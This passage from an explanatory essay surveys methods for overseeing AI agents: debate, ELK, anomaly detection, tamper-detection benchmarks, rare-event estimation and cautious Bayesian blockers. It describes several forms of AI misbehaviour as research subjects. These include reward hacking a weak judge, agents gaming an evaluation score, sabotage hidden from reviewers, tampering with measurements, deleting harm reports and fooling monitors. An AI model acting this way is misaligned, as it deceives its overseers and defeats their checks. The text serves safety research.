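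*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers designed the questions so that about half the participants would start with a mistaken belief.

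| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped judges, but a single adviser did not. Judges who had read a debate still did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and a third of the verdicts were wrong even with the best method. Longer debates might do better, since each side had only three turns of up to 100 words.

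Debaters can also win verdicts with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used extra words, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The estimate is uncertain (2.9 to 14.2 points), and the researchers had kept only debates that swayed at least one AI judge. Training debaters to win would also select for whatever sways the judge.

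When the judge is an AI, the results depend on which models are paired. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second instance of that model critiqued it. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two, it made no difference.

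Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two failed pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could measure both conditions before relying on an assistant. It could also save money by stopping after one critique, which gave most of the benefit, since further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

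The most encouraging result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google model trained on maths problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also acted as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap to the answer key.

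This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's replies to 150 words. In earlier runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed the problem but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. The researchers noticed and corrected the exploit on problems with known answers. An overseer judging actions with unknown consequences would find it harder to tell whether the critic was informing or misleading the judge.

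### Learning more than the teacher knows

Weak-to-strong generalisation might also produce a blocker that is better than the overseer who labelled its training data. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's performance, *s* is the strong student's performance when trained on the teacher's labels, and *c* is the student's performance when trained on correct labels. If *w* is 60%, *s* is 75% and *c* is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between *w* and *c*.

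*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, this typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. The method did poorly at learning which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to the judgement a blocker needs.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much higher figure on chat data with two small open models. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days by refining earlier methods. Claude agents then recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit their ideas to an evaluation server, so someone already had the correct labels. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and the gains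 vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

For a blocker, the kinds of errors the student avoids matter more than the overall percentage. If an overseer mislabels one catastrophic action in ten because her attention slips, the mistakes follow no pattern, and a capable student may ignore them. But if she labels every cold-weather fault as safe, the student can predict her labels better by learning the same mistake. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to separate such systematic errors from the rest of what the student learns. The student receives a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's weaknesses, during training, and a description of an ideal evaluator in use. This could correct a weakness that someone can describe, but the overseer of the fleet update doesn't know she has one.

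### Chains of overseers

If an overseer can't judge a much stronger agent, a series of smaller steps might work. People check a model slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trust it, it helps them check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the agent. Every step has to succeed, because a model that wrongly passes its check then helps check the next one. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time.

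Adding steps to a chain of overseers makes each step easier but adds chances to fail, so there is a best number of steps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 91% of the time. Suppose the rules favour the overseer, so that it wins 91% of the time against an agent of equal ability, but the agent is 800 points more capable. By the paper's formula, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of two steps 25%, four steps 33% and eight steps 27%. If the rules favour the agent at equal ability, extra steps appear only to lower the chance of success.

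Engels and colleagues had language models of different abilities play four games. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and fitted lines relating those ratings to skill in each game. From these lines, they estimated how often the best chain would succeed against an agent rated 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
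|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side in a debate about a factual question | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the agent put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate, but a judge who guesses at random would succeed half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap between overseer and agent widens. Engels and colleagues also assume that the steps are independent. In a real chain, later models could miss the same flaw as the first model, or a deceptive one could deliberately pass it on.

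Stronger models won Backdoor Code more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. Contrary to what sceptics would expect, these working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. This differs from what Zhou and colleagues found about wrong maths answers. The Backdoor Code result may not carry over to serious attacks, since the flaws were simple and often obvious to people.

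### Is a catastrophe easier to judge than a wrong answer?

All of these tests involved judging whether an answer was right or which side won a game. A blocker needs to know only whether an action is catastrophic, which may be easier to judge. For example, an overseer of the particle accelerator needs to know how bad the worst failure could be, but not whether the accelerator will produce good physics.

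A critic can also prove danger with a single example. If it names a temperature at which the brakes fail, the overseer can test one car in a cold chamber, even if she could never have found that temperature herself. Elasky and colleagues' results support this. Where critics helped, they cut judges' approvals of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This help is valuable because AI judges tend to err towards approval. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

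Proving that an action is safe is much harder than proving that it is dangerous, because a proof of safety has to cover every situation. If a critic finds no dangerous temperature, that shows there is none only if the critic would have found one. A blocker that stops an action only when the critic demonstrates a danger will miss whatever the critic misses. If the blocker instead requires a proof of safety, it will have to check long arguments that may hide an error, and it will block many harmless actions.

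Catastrophes also depend on facts outside the text under review. A judge can check a maths solution against the problem, and researchers can check her verdict against the answer. In 1935, two debaters could have argued about whether chlorofluorocarbons were toxic or flammable, and the judge could have tested for both. But the debate would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer unless a debater already suspected it or worked it out.

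### Shared blind spots and exploitation

Debate can reveal only what at least one debater knows or can discover. Barnes and Christiano limited their goal to cases where the agent knows that its plan has consequences people would reject. If the brake fault is an honest mistake, a critic copied from the agent may make the same mistake. But the critic has a reason to look for faults, and it can run tests that the agent skipped. A critic from another company might know different things, but it also has to be capable enough to help.

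An agent could also exploit the overseer's assistants. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that performing well on average gives a system little protection against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. FAR.AI researchers trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games. A trusted model that is weaker than the agent would presumably be easier for the agent to exploit.

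The risk depends partly on whether training rewards the agent for fooling its checker. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for debate and similar methods, where the checker's verdict is the reward, and as low to medium for tools that only inspect a finished system. Saunders and colleagues' design for Atari games is one of the riskier ones, because the agent loses points whenever the blocker stops it. Developers could leave the blocker's verdicts out of training, but the agent would then have less reason to stop proposing catastrophic actions.

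Rewarding a critic for exposing the agent reduces this risk if the two compete, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The Alignment Research Center hopes to catch deception by looking inside the agent. An action that looks harmless because it is harmless might have a different internal cause from one the agent chose because it would look harmless.

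## Can the agent's own knowledge reveal what an action will do?

A blocker might look inside the agent that proposed an action instead of relying on what AI assistants say about it. Suppose the agent wrote the fleet update to disable the brakes. To choose a fault that stays hidden until winter, it had to work out that the brakes would fail below −15 °C and that nobody would test them at that temperature. A neural network does this kind of reasoning by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, anew for each input. A company that runs the agent on its own computers can record all the activations, and the forecast that the overseer lacks should be somewhere in that record.

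If a program could find this forecast and put it into words, the overseer would not have to foresee the harm herself. She would read that a thousand cars will lose their brakes, and would only have to decide that this must not happen.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is knowledge that a system has but does not reveal in its output. The center's 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, uses the example of SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. Its owners watch the vault through cameras and train the system to keep the diamond in view. If a thief takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of the cameras, the owners still see a diamond, so they reward the system as if it had succeeded.

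SmartVault's predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. To forecast this well, it has to keep track of things the cameras miss. For example, it can predict that the picture will stay the same after the theft only if it represents the photograph in some way. So its activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone, even when its predicted video shows the diamond in place.

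The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions in plain language. They use situations simple enough for people to know the right answers. Two very different reporters could come out of this training. An honest reporter, which the center calls a direct translator, passes on what the predictor represents. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal:

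| What the cameras show | What has happened | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond in place | The diamond is in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The diamond in place | The diamond is gone | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters disagree only about the second situation, which people cannot label correctly because they believe the diamond is there. If the owners leave all such situations out of the training data, both reporters match every label. If some remain, the wrong reporter fits the data better. For example, if people were fooled in 1,000 out of 100,000 situations, the human simulator would match every label, while the honest reporter would match only 99%.

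A reporter for the fleet update could fail in the same way. If engineers trained it on their own judgments of earlier updates, it might learn to predict what an engineer would conclude from reading the code. It would then approve the update, just as a learned blocker would.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the difference between direct translation and human simulation using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and how they affect one another. The predictor has one diagram of the vault and a person has another. Direct translation would match the hidden variables in the two diagrams, which nobody knows how to do. A human simulator matches only the observations, then infers everything else as the person would.

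More cameras would help, especially if they watched each other. The Alignment Research Center recommends many independent sensors but does not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. It also considers it dangerous for the owners to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because an honest reporter gives different answers in the two situations in the table and a human simulator does not. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers at random. The center considered several other training methods and concluded that none would always produce an honest reporter.

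### Looking safe for an unusual reason

A blocker might not need the agent to put its knowledge into words. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a model that predicts what the cameras guarding a diamond in a vault will see over the next hour. The model may predict that all the cameras will show a diamond both on an ordinary night and after a theft, but for different reasons. On an ordinary night it predicts this because the diamond is there, and after a theft because someone has given all the cameras a false picture.

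Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to notice when the reason has changed. In a blocker, it might work like this:

1. Engineers collect actions that they understand well enough to be sure they are safe.
2. They identify what happens inside the agent when it predicts that these actions will look good to a reviewer.
3. When the agent proposes a new action, the blocker checks whether the same internal process explains why the action looks good. If not, the blocker stops it.

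An honest agent expects an ordinary update to pass review because the brake code returns the right pressure, while a dishonest agent expects its sabotaged update to pass because reviewers don't test in the cold. Given only a set of actions that people can correctly judge safe, the blocker could detect this difference even if nobody had thought of cold weather.

But a safe new idea may also work for a new reason. A safe particle accelerator, for example, might rely on physics that none of its overseers had seen used before. A blocker that stopped every action with an unfamiliar internal explanation would be another form of default refusal. To do better, it has to determine whether an unfamiliar mechanism makes an action safe or only makes it look safe.

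### Experiments with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models' activations reveal the difference between a task that succeeded and one that only appears to have succeeded. It introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success even when the task has failed.

The simplest dataset represents the vault as a short Python program, in which a list contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two checks, so all three measurements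 indicate that the diamond is safe.

Each dataset has a trusted part and an untrusted part. The trusted examples are simple enough that the measurements are always correct. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes wrong, and the detector is never given labels showing when. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. In 10% of the untrusted examples, tampering makes all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there when it isn't. In another 40%, all three correctly indicate that it is there.

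Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to turn these models into tampering detectors without using the true answers. If the three checks disagree, someone has probably tried to fool them and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise these cases, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering. They also trained a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, guessing that fake successes would look stranger than real ones.

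They scored each technique by how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%. They compared the techniques with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted examples.

| Dataset | Measurements | Result without true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that guard a diamond | Three checks on the vault's contents | Four techniques beat the baselines |
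| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and transaction records | Three techniques beat the baselines, and the one using failed tampering did best |
| Instructions for editing a text | Three properties of the edited text | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Programs with 5 to 10 test cases each | Whether each test passes | No technique beat the baselines |

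Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the best techniques came to matching a detector trained on the true answers. They write in their results that no technique came close on the diamond programs or the stories, but they say in their discussion that the best techniques on both datasets almost matched that detector.

On the stories, some simple probes trained on trusted examples scored well below 50%, which means they tended to rank fakes above real successes. They had learned something that fitted every trusted example but was misleading on other examples. This is the same kind of failure as the human simulator, seen in an experiment where researchers could check the answers.

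Roger and colleagues think the main reason for the failure on the fourth dataset is that its models were poor at predicting test results. They also point out that a model may be able to predict whether a program passes a few tests without knowing whether the program is correct. In that case, the activations might not contain information about correctness, and no probe could find it.

The results on the first two datasets are encouraging because the detectors found tampering that nobody had labelled. On the diamond programs, two of the techniques also stayed accurate when the researchers varied the share of fakes, which is useful because real tampering would presumably be rarer. But people designed the tampering in advance, and no agent was trying to evade detection. An agent that tampers only when it is sure to succeed would leave few failed attempts to learn from. The techniques did worse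 on the third and fourth datasets, which had no failed attempts that left strong evidence.

### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center also plans to use the agent's internal structure to estimate how often the agent would trigger a catastrophe detector. The estimate should not require finding an input that leads to catastrophe.

Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. Researchers examine the agent's network and find 20 features, one behind each kind of extreme. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

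(1/100)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>−40</sup>

Random testing could not measure a probability this small. Researchers can estimate it by measuring each feature separately, but the estimate is correct only if the features are independent. Suppose that on one input in a million the agent decides to cause harm, and this decision activates all 20 features together. The true probability is then at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is 10<sup>34</sup> times the estimate. Each feature could still be active on 1% of inputs, so researchers who measured them one at a time would not notice the error.

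The Alignment Research Center gives its own example of how the assumption fails. A network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, calculates the same function again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimate that models the network one layer at a time doesn't account for both answers coming from the same calculation. It treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. The center considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and thinks an estimate has to model the whole network at once.

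A good estimate must also allow for catastrophic inputs that nobody can find. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of *N* inputs causes a catastrophe, and otherwise none does. If working out which is true would take too much computation, a reasonable estimate for a random input is 1/(2*N*). But a method whose estimate must be exactly right for some real set of inputs has to give an estimate of zero unless it can determine that the dangerous input exists.

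In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the center's first published test of such methods. Instead of a catastrophe, they estimated the probability that a small language model would choose a particular word, or piece of a word, as its next output. To find the true probabilities, they ran three models, with one, two and four layers, on 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. They then picked outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would usually miss these outputs.

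They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the event more likely, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input a thousand times more common than it would normally be, each occurrence counts for a thousandth.
- Activation extrapolation records activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme ones would occur. The main version splits each recorded activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

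Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which may be impossible for the catastrophes that matter most.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that treating the two parts as independent mainly made estimates for rare events too high. In the example with 20 features, the same assumption made the estimate far too low, so its effect depends on how the parts of the network are related. Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it found no suitable input. Wu and Hilton had corrected for such zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real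 catastrophe.

Parulekar and Liu's own method avoids the independence assumption by estimating the rare event's probability in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen output, generates variations of them, and repeats this with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is also the safer error in an audit of catastrophic risk.

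Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Its researchers conjecture that whatever sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate at least as well. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on a simple type of untrained network, where estimates made without running the network were more accurate than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that an estimate has to account for. Researchers do not yet fully understand even the trained networks in the center's *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers each, while large language models have billions.

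If the research succeeds, developers could train an agent to reduce its estimated chance of catastrophe, so the blocker would have fewer catastrophic actions to catch. But the estimate might not help anyone understand a particular action. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network's structure could be as large and as hard for people to understand as the network itself, and only an algorithm would use it.

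### Turning activations into text

Other researchers want explanations that people can read. Their field, interpretability, has recently become more practical. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of how a model works had proved difficult to reach. The need for interpretability tools is growing because models' written reasoning now reveals less about what they are doing, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

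Anthropic has made more progress in translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which encourages descriptions that contain the information in the activation.

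This method is attractive for a blocker because nobody has to label the descriptions as right or wrong. In SmartVault, people's mistaken labels favour the human simulator, but here the reward comes from the activation itself. However, the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that helps the second copy but misleads a human reader.

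The descriptions have nevertheless been useful. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it, and confirmed the findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with access to the descriptions outperformed those without them.

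Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A blocker could use them as an extra check, stopping an action if the tool's description of the agent's activations mentions harm or concealment. A description that mentions neither would be weak evidence of safety, because the tool might have missed the relevant activation or described it wrongly.

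Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a simpler kind of detector in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, to detect harmful text without training a classifier. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a detector might recognise that an agent is thinking about explosives, but recognising that a particular brake function will fail in winter is much harder, because the same neurons may be active whenever the agent works on brakes.

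An agent more capable than people may also use concepts that people have no words for. This may matter less for a deliberate catastrophe, because the agent's plan probably includes some consequence that people can name, such as cars that cannot stop. The overseer could block the plan because of that consequence without understanding the rest.

Developers have to decide whether to use a monitor's findings in training, as they do with a blocker's verdicts. Penalising the agent for what the monitor finds might remove the dangerous plan, or only change the agent's activations so that the monitor no longer detects the plan.

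### When the agent does not know

All these methods need the agent to have the relevant knowledge. Suppose the brake fault is an honest mistake, and the agent believes the update works in all weather. Even an honest reporter would then answer that the brakes are safe. Mechanistic anomaly detection would find nothing unusual, because the agent expects the update to pass review for the same reason as every earlier one.

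The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident. This is plausible for a doomsday device, which would take long, deliberate work. It is less convincing for the fleet update or the chemical plant, where one wrong character or mistaken forecast could cause a catastrophe.

Some cases fall between deliberate sabotage and complete ignorance because the agent has doubts. Suppose it considers the brakes 98% likely to work in the cold and goes ahead with the update because its objective puts too little weight on the 2% chance of failure. An honest reporter would disclose that chance, and the overseer would certainly block the update. ELK could therefore prevent some catastrophes that the agent does not intend or expect, as long as the agent knows they are possible.

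In other cases, the agent has all the facts but has never put them together. It may know that an old software library treats any reading below −15 °C as a broken sensor, and also that its own code sets the brake pressure to zero when a sensor breaks. If it never considers the two facts together, its activations contain no forecast of brake failure. Roger and colleagues raised this problem about programs and their tests. An agent that only has to predict whether its update will pass the company's tests doesn't need to work out what the update will do in winter.

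An overseer could require the agent to forecast the update's effects at every temperature before she considers the update. A blocker could then read both the forecast and the activations behind it. But this protects her only if the forecast is right, and the same is true if a separate predictor makes it. In 1935, an agent asked to forecast the effects of chlorofluorocarbons could have honestly predicted no harm, unless it had worked out the ozone chemistry itself.

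## Can a separate predictor estimate the harm instead?

A blocker could use a separate program that only predicts the consequences of actions. This predictor would estimate the probability that the fleet update will cause crashes, and the blocker would stop the update if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The overseer would still decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk to accept, but she would not have to evaluate the code.

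A learned blocker copies the overseer's verdicts, so it misses the same harms she does. A predictor can instead learn from crash records, brake measurements and the physics of friction, so it might foresee a harm that she would not. It could also catch a fault that the agent has no information about, which inspecting the agent's activations would not reveal. However, it is hard to know when to trust a low estimate of harm.

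### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a way to limit risk when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. Always acting on the highest harm estimate avoids this. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method must also account for plausibility.

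A theory here is an account of the world that gives a probability to everything the predictor might observe. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the predictor multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The updated weights are called posterior weights. For example, if there are two theories with equal prior weights, and they gave the observation probabilities of 80% and 20%, their posterior weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

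Suppose the predictor has three theories about the fleet update:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes work in all weather | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The brakes respond late in heavy rain | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| The brakes fail below −15 °C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The usual way to combine them is to add up the last column, which gives an average harm probability of 0.0117. If the blocker stops anything above 0.1, it allows the update. Bengio and colleagues instead use the harm probability from the theory with the largest number in the last column. Here that is the third theory, whose harm probability is 0.9, so the blocker stops the update.

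Not every far-fetched theory can block an action. If the third theory had a weight of 0.001, its product would be 0.0009. The second theory would then have the largest product, and the blocker would allow the update because 0.02 is below the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior weight above zero, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has the largest weight. Because the chosen theory is the one with the largest product of weight and harm probability, another theory can then be chosen only if it gives harm a higher probability than the true theory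 does.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. With too few, the method can fail, as it would if the third theory were true but still had a weight of only 0.001.

### When the agent affects what the predictor sees

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never gain the largest weight, but its weight is unlikely to fall far. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of it ever dropping below a given fraction of its prior weight is at most that fraction. For example, the chance of it ever dropping below a twentieth of its prior weight is at most 5%.

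They use this to decide which theories the blocker should consider. The blocker ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory that has at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among those it keeps. In the example, the third theory has 1% of the combined weight. With *α* = 0.05 the blocker drops this theory and allows the update, and with *α* = 0.004 it keeps the theory and stops the update.

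The guarantee is that the blocker never underestimates the true harm probability, at any step, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that

*α* < *δ* × (prior weight of the true theory)

If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.1 and we accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, *α* must be below 0.005. If its prior weight was one in a million, *α* must be below 0.00000005, and the blocker has to keep theories that almost nobody would believe. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the developers have to guess how small its prior weight might be.

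### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simple game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent picks one of ten slot machines. Ten yes-or-no features describe each machine, and an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise its payout. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

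The researchers ran 10,000 games with each blocker and several thresholds. For comparison, they included a blocker that knew the true theory. It kept deaths near zero when the threshold was low enough, but it let many agents die when it allowed actions with a harm probability of up to 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

The blocker that averaged over all the theories also prevented every death at low thresholds, but allowed frequent deaths at higher ones. The cautious blocker rejected few actions when *α* was close to 1, and agents often died. As *α* approached 0, it rejected almost everything, so agents rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values of *α*, it performed about as well as the averaging blocker, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The rule designed for independent observations was about as restrictive as the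 cautious blocker with a low *α*.

The cautious rule had no clear advantage over averaging in this game. That is not very surprising, because the predictor started with the correct set of theories and could calculate every update, so its weights were exactly right. Caution should help more when the true theory has too little weight, which the game did not test.

The guarantee was also weak at practical settings. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires *α* to be below about 0.00005. At larger values of *α*, the blocker overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action's true harm probability was 0.5, a blocker with a large *α* usually underestimated it.

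### What caution costs

If the weights in the fleet example are accurate, about 12 out of 1,000 such updates would cause harm. Averaging with a threshold of 0.1 allows all 1,000, while the cautious rule stops them all, including about 988 harmless ones. Averaging with a threshold of 0.01 would also stop them all, and that threshold would be more sensible anyway when the harm is a thousand cars without brakes. Using the cautious rule, and so blocking more harmless updates, is justified mainly when the company doesn't trust the weights.

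Untested conditions pose a harder problem. If all the company's data come from summer drives, the theory that the brakes work in all weather and the theory that they fail in the cold predict the data equally well, so more summer data will never change the ratio between their weights. This helps the blocker, which can keep the cold-weather theory even if no overseer has thought of it. But theories in which the brakes fail above 3,000 metres, or on the first of March, fit the data equally well. If the blocker keeps all such theories, it will stop every update, as default refusal would. To avoid this, the prior has to give the cold-weather theory much more weight than the first-of-March theory, and choosing such a prior requires some knowledge of how brakes fail.

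Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. The blocker would then depend on a person who knows what is safe.

### Where the overseer's judgement comes back

The true theory needs some prior weight. If people write the list of theories, it will contain only dangers they can imagine. A list from 1935 would have had no theory in which chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer. A predictor could instead consider every theory that can be written as a computer program, giving more weight to shorter programs. It would then not be limited to dangers people can imagine, but the true theory might start with a tiny weight.

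Leaving out the true theory can make the predictor almost certain of a false one. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The predictor puts almost all its weight on one theory, then on the other, and keeps switching forever. If one of the theories implied that an action was safe, the predictor would sometimes rate the action as almost certainly safe, and the blocker would allow it.

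The predictor also has to calculate the weights. Exact calculation is impossible for realistic sets of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them. Finding the cautious theory requires a further search each time the agent proposes an action. The networks will make errors, and an agent may learn to find actions whose harm they underestimate, exploiting the predictor's mistakes instead of the overseer's.

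The method depends most directly on the overseer's judgement when it estimates harm. It needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open where the data will come from. If the data are the overseer's verdicts on past actions, the predictor becomes another learned blocker and shares her blind spots. She could instead label outcomes, such as a car being unable to stop, and let the predictor forecast whether an action will lead to them. But she would still have to recognise an outcome as harmful when someone describes it to her.

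The record of harm can also be wrong. Suppose a predictor is considering two theories, one in which the harm signal appears when harm has occurred and another in which it appears when someone has recorded harm. Both theories fit equally well while the records are accurate. But if an agent causes a crash and deletes the report, only the second theory correctly predicts the empty record. The predictor would then learn that harm means recorded harm, and that deleting reports prevents it.

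Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. If *α* is small enough, the blocker very probably keeps both theories until the first time the records fail. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the blocker can stop the first attempt to tamper. It must stop that attempt, because successful tampering would reduce the weight of that theory.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

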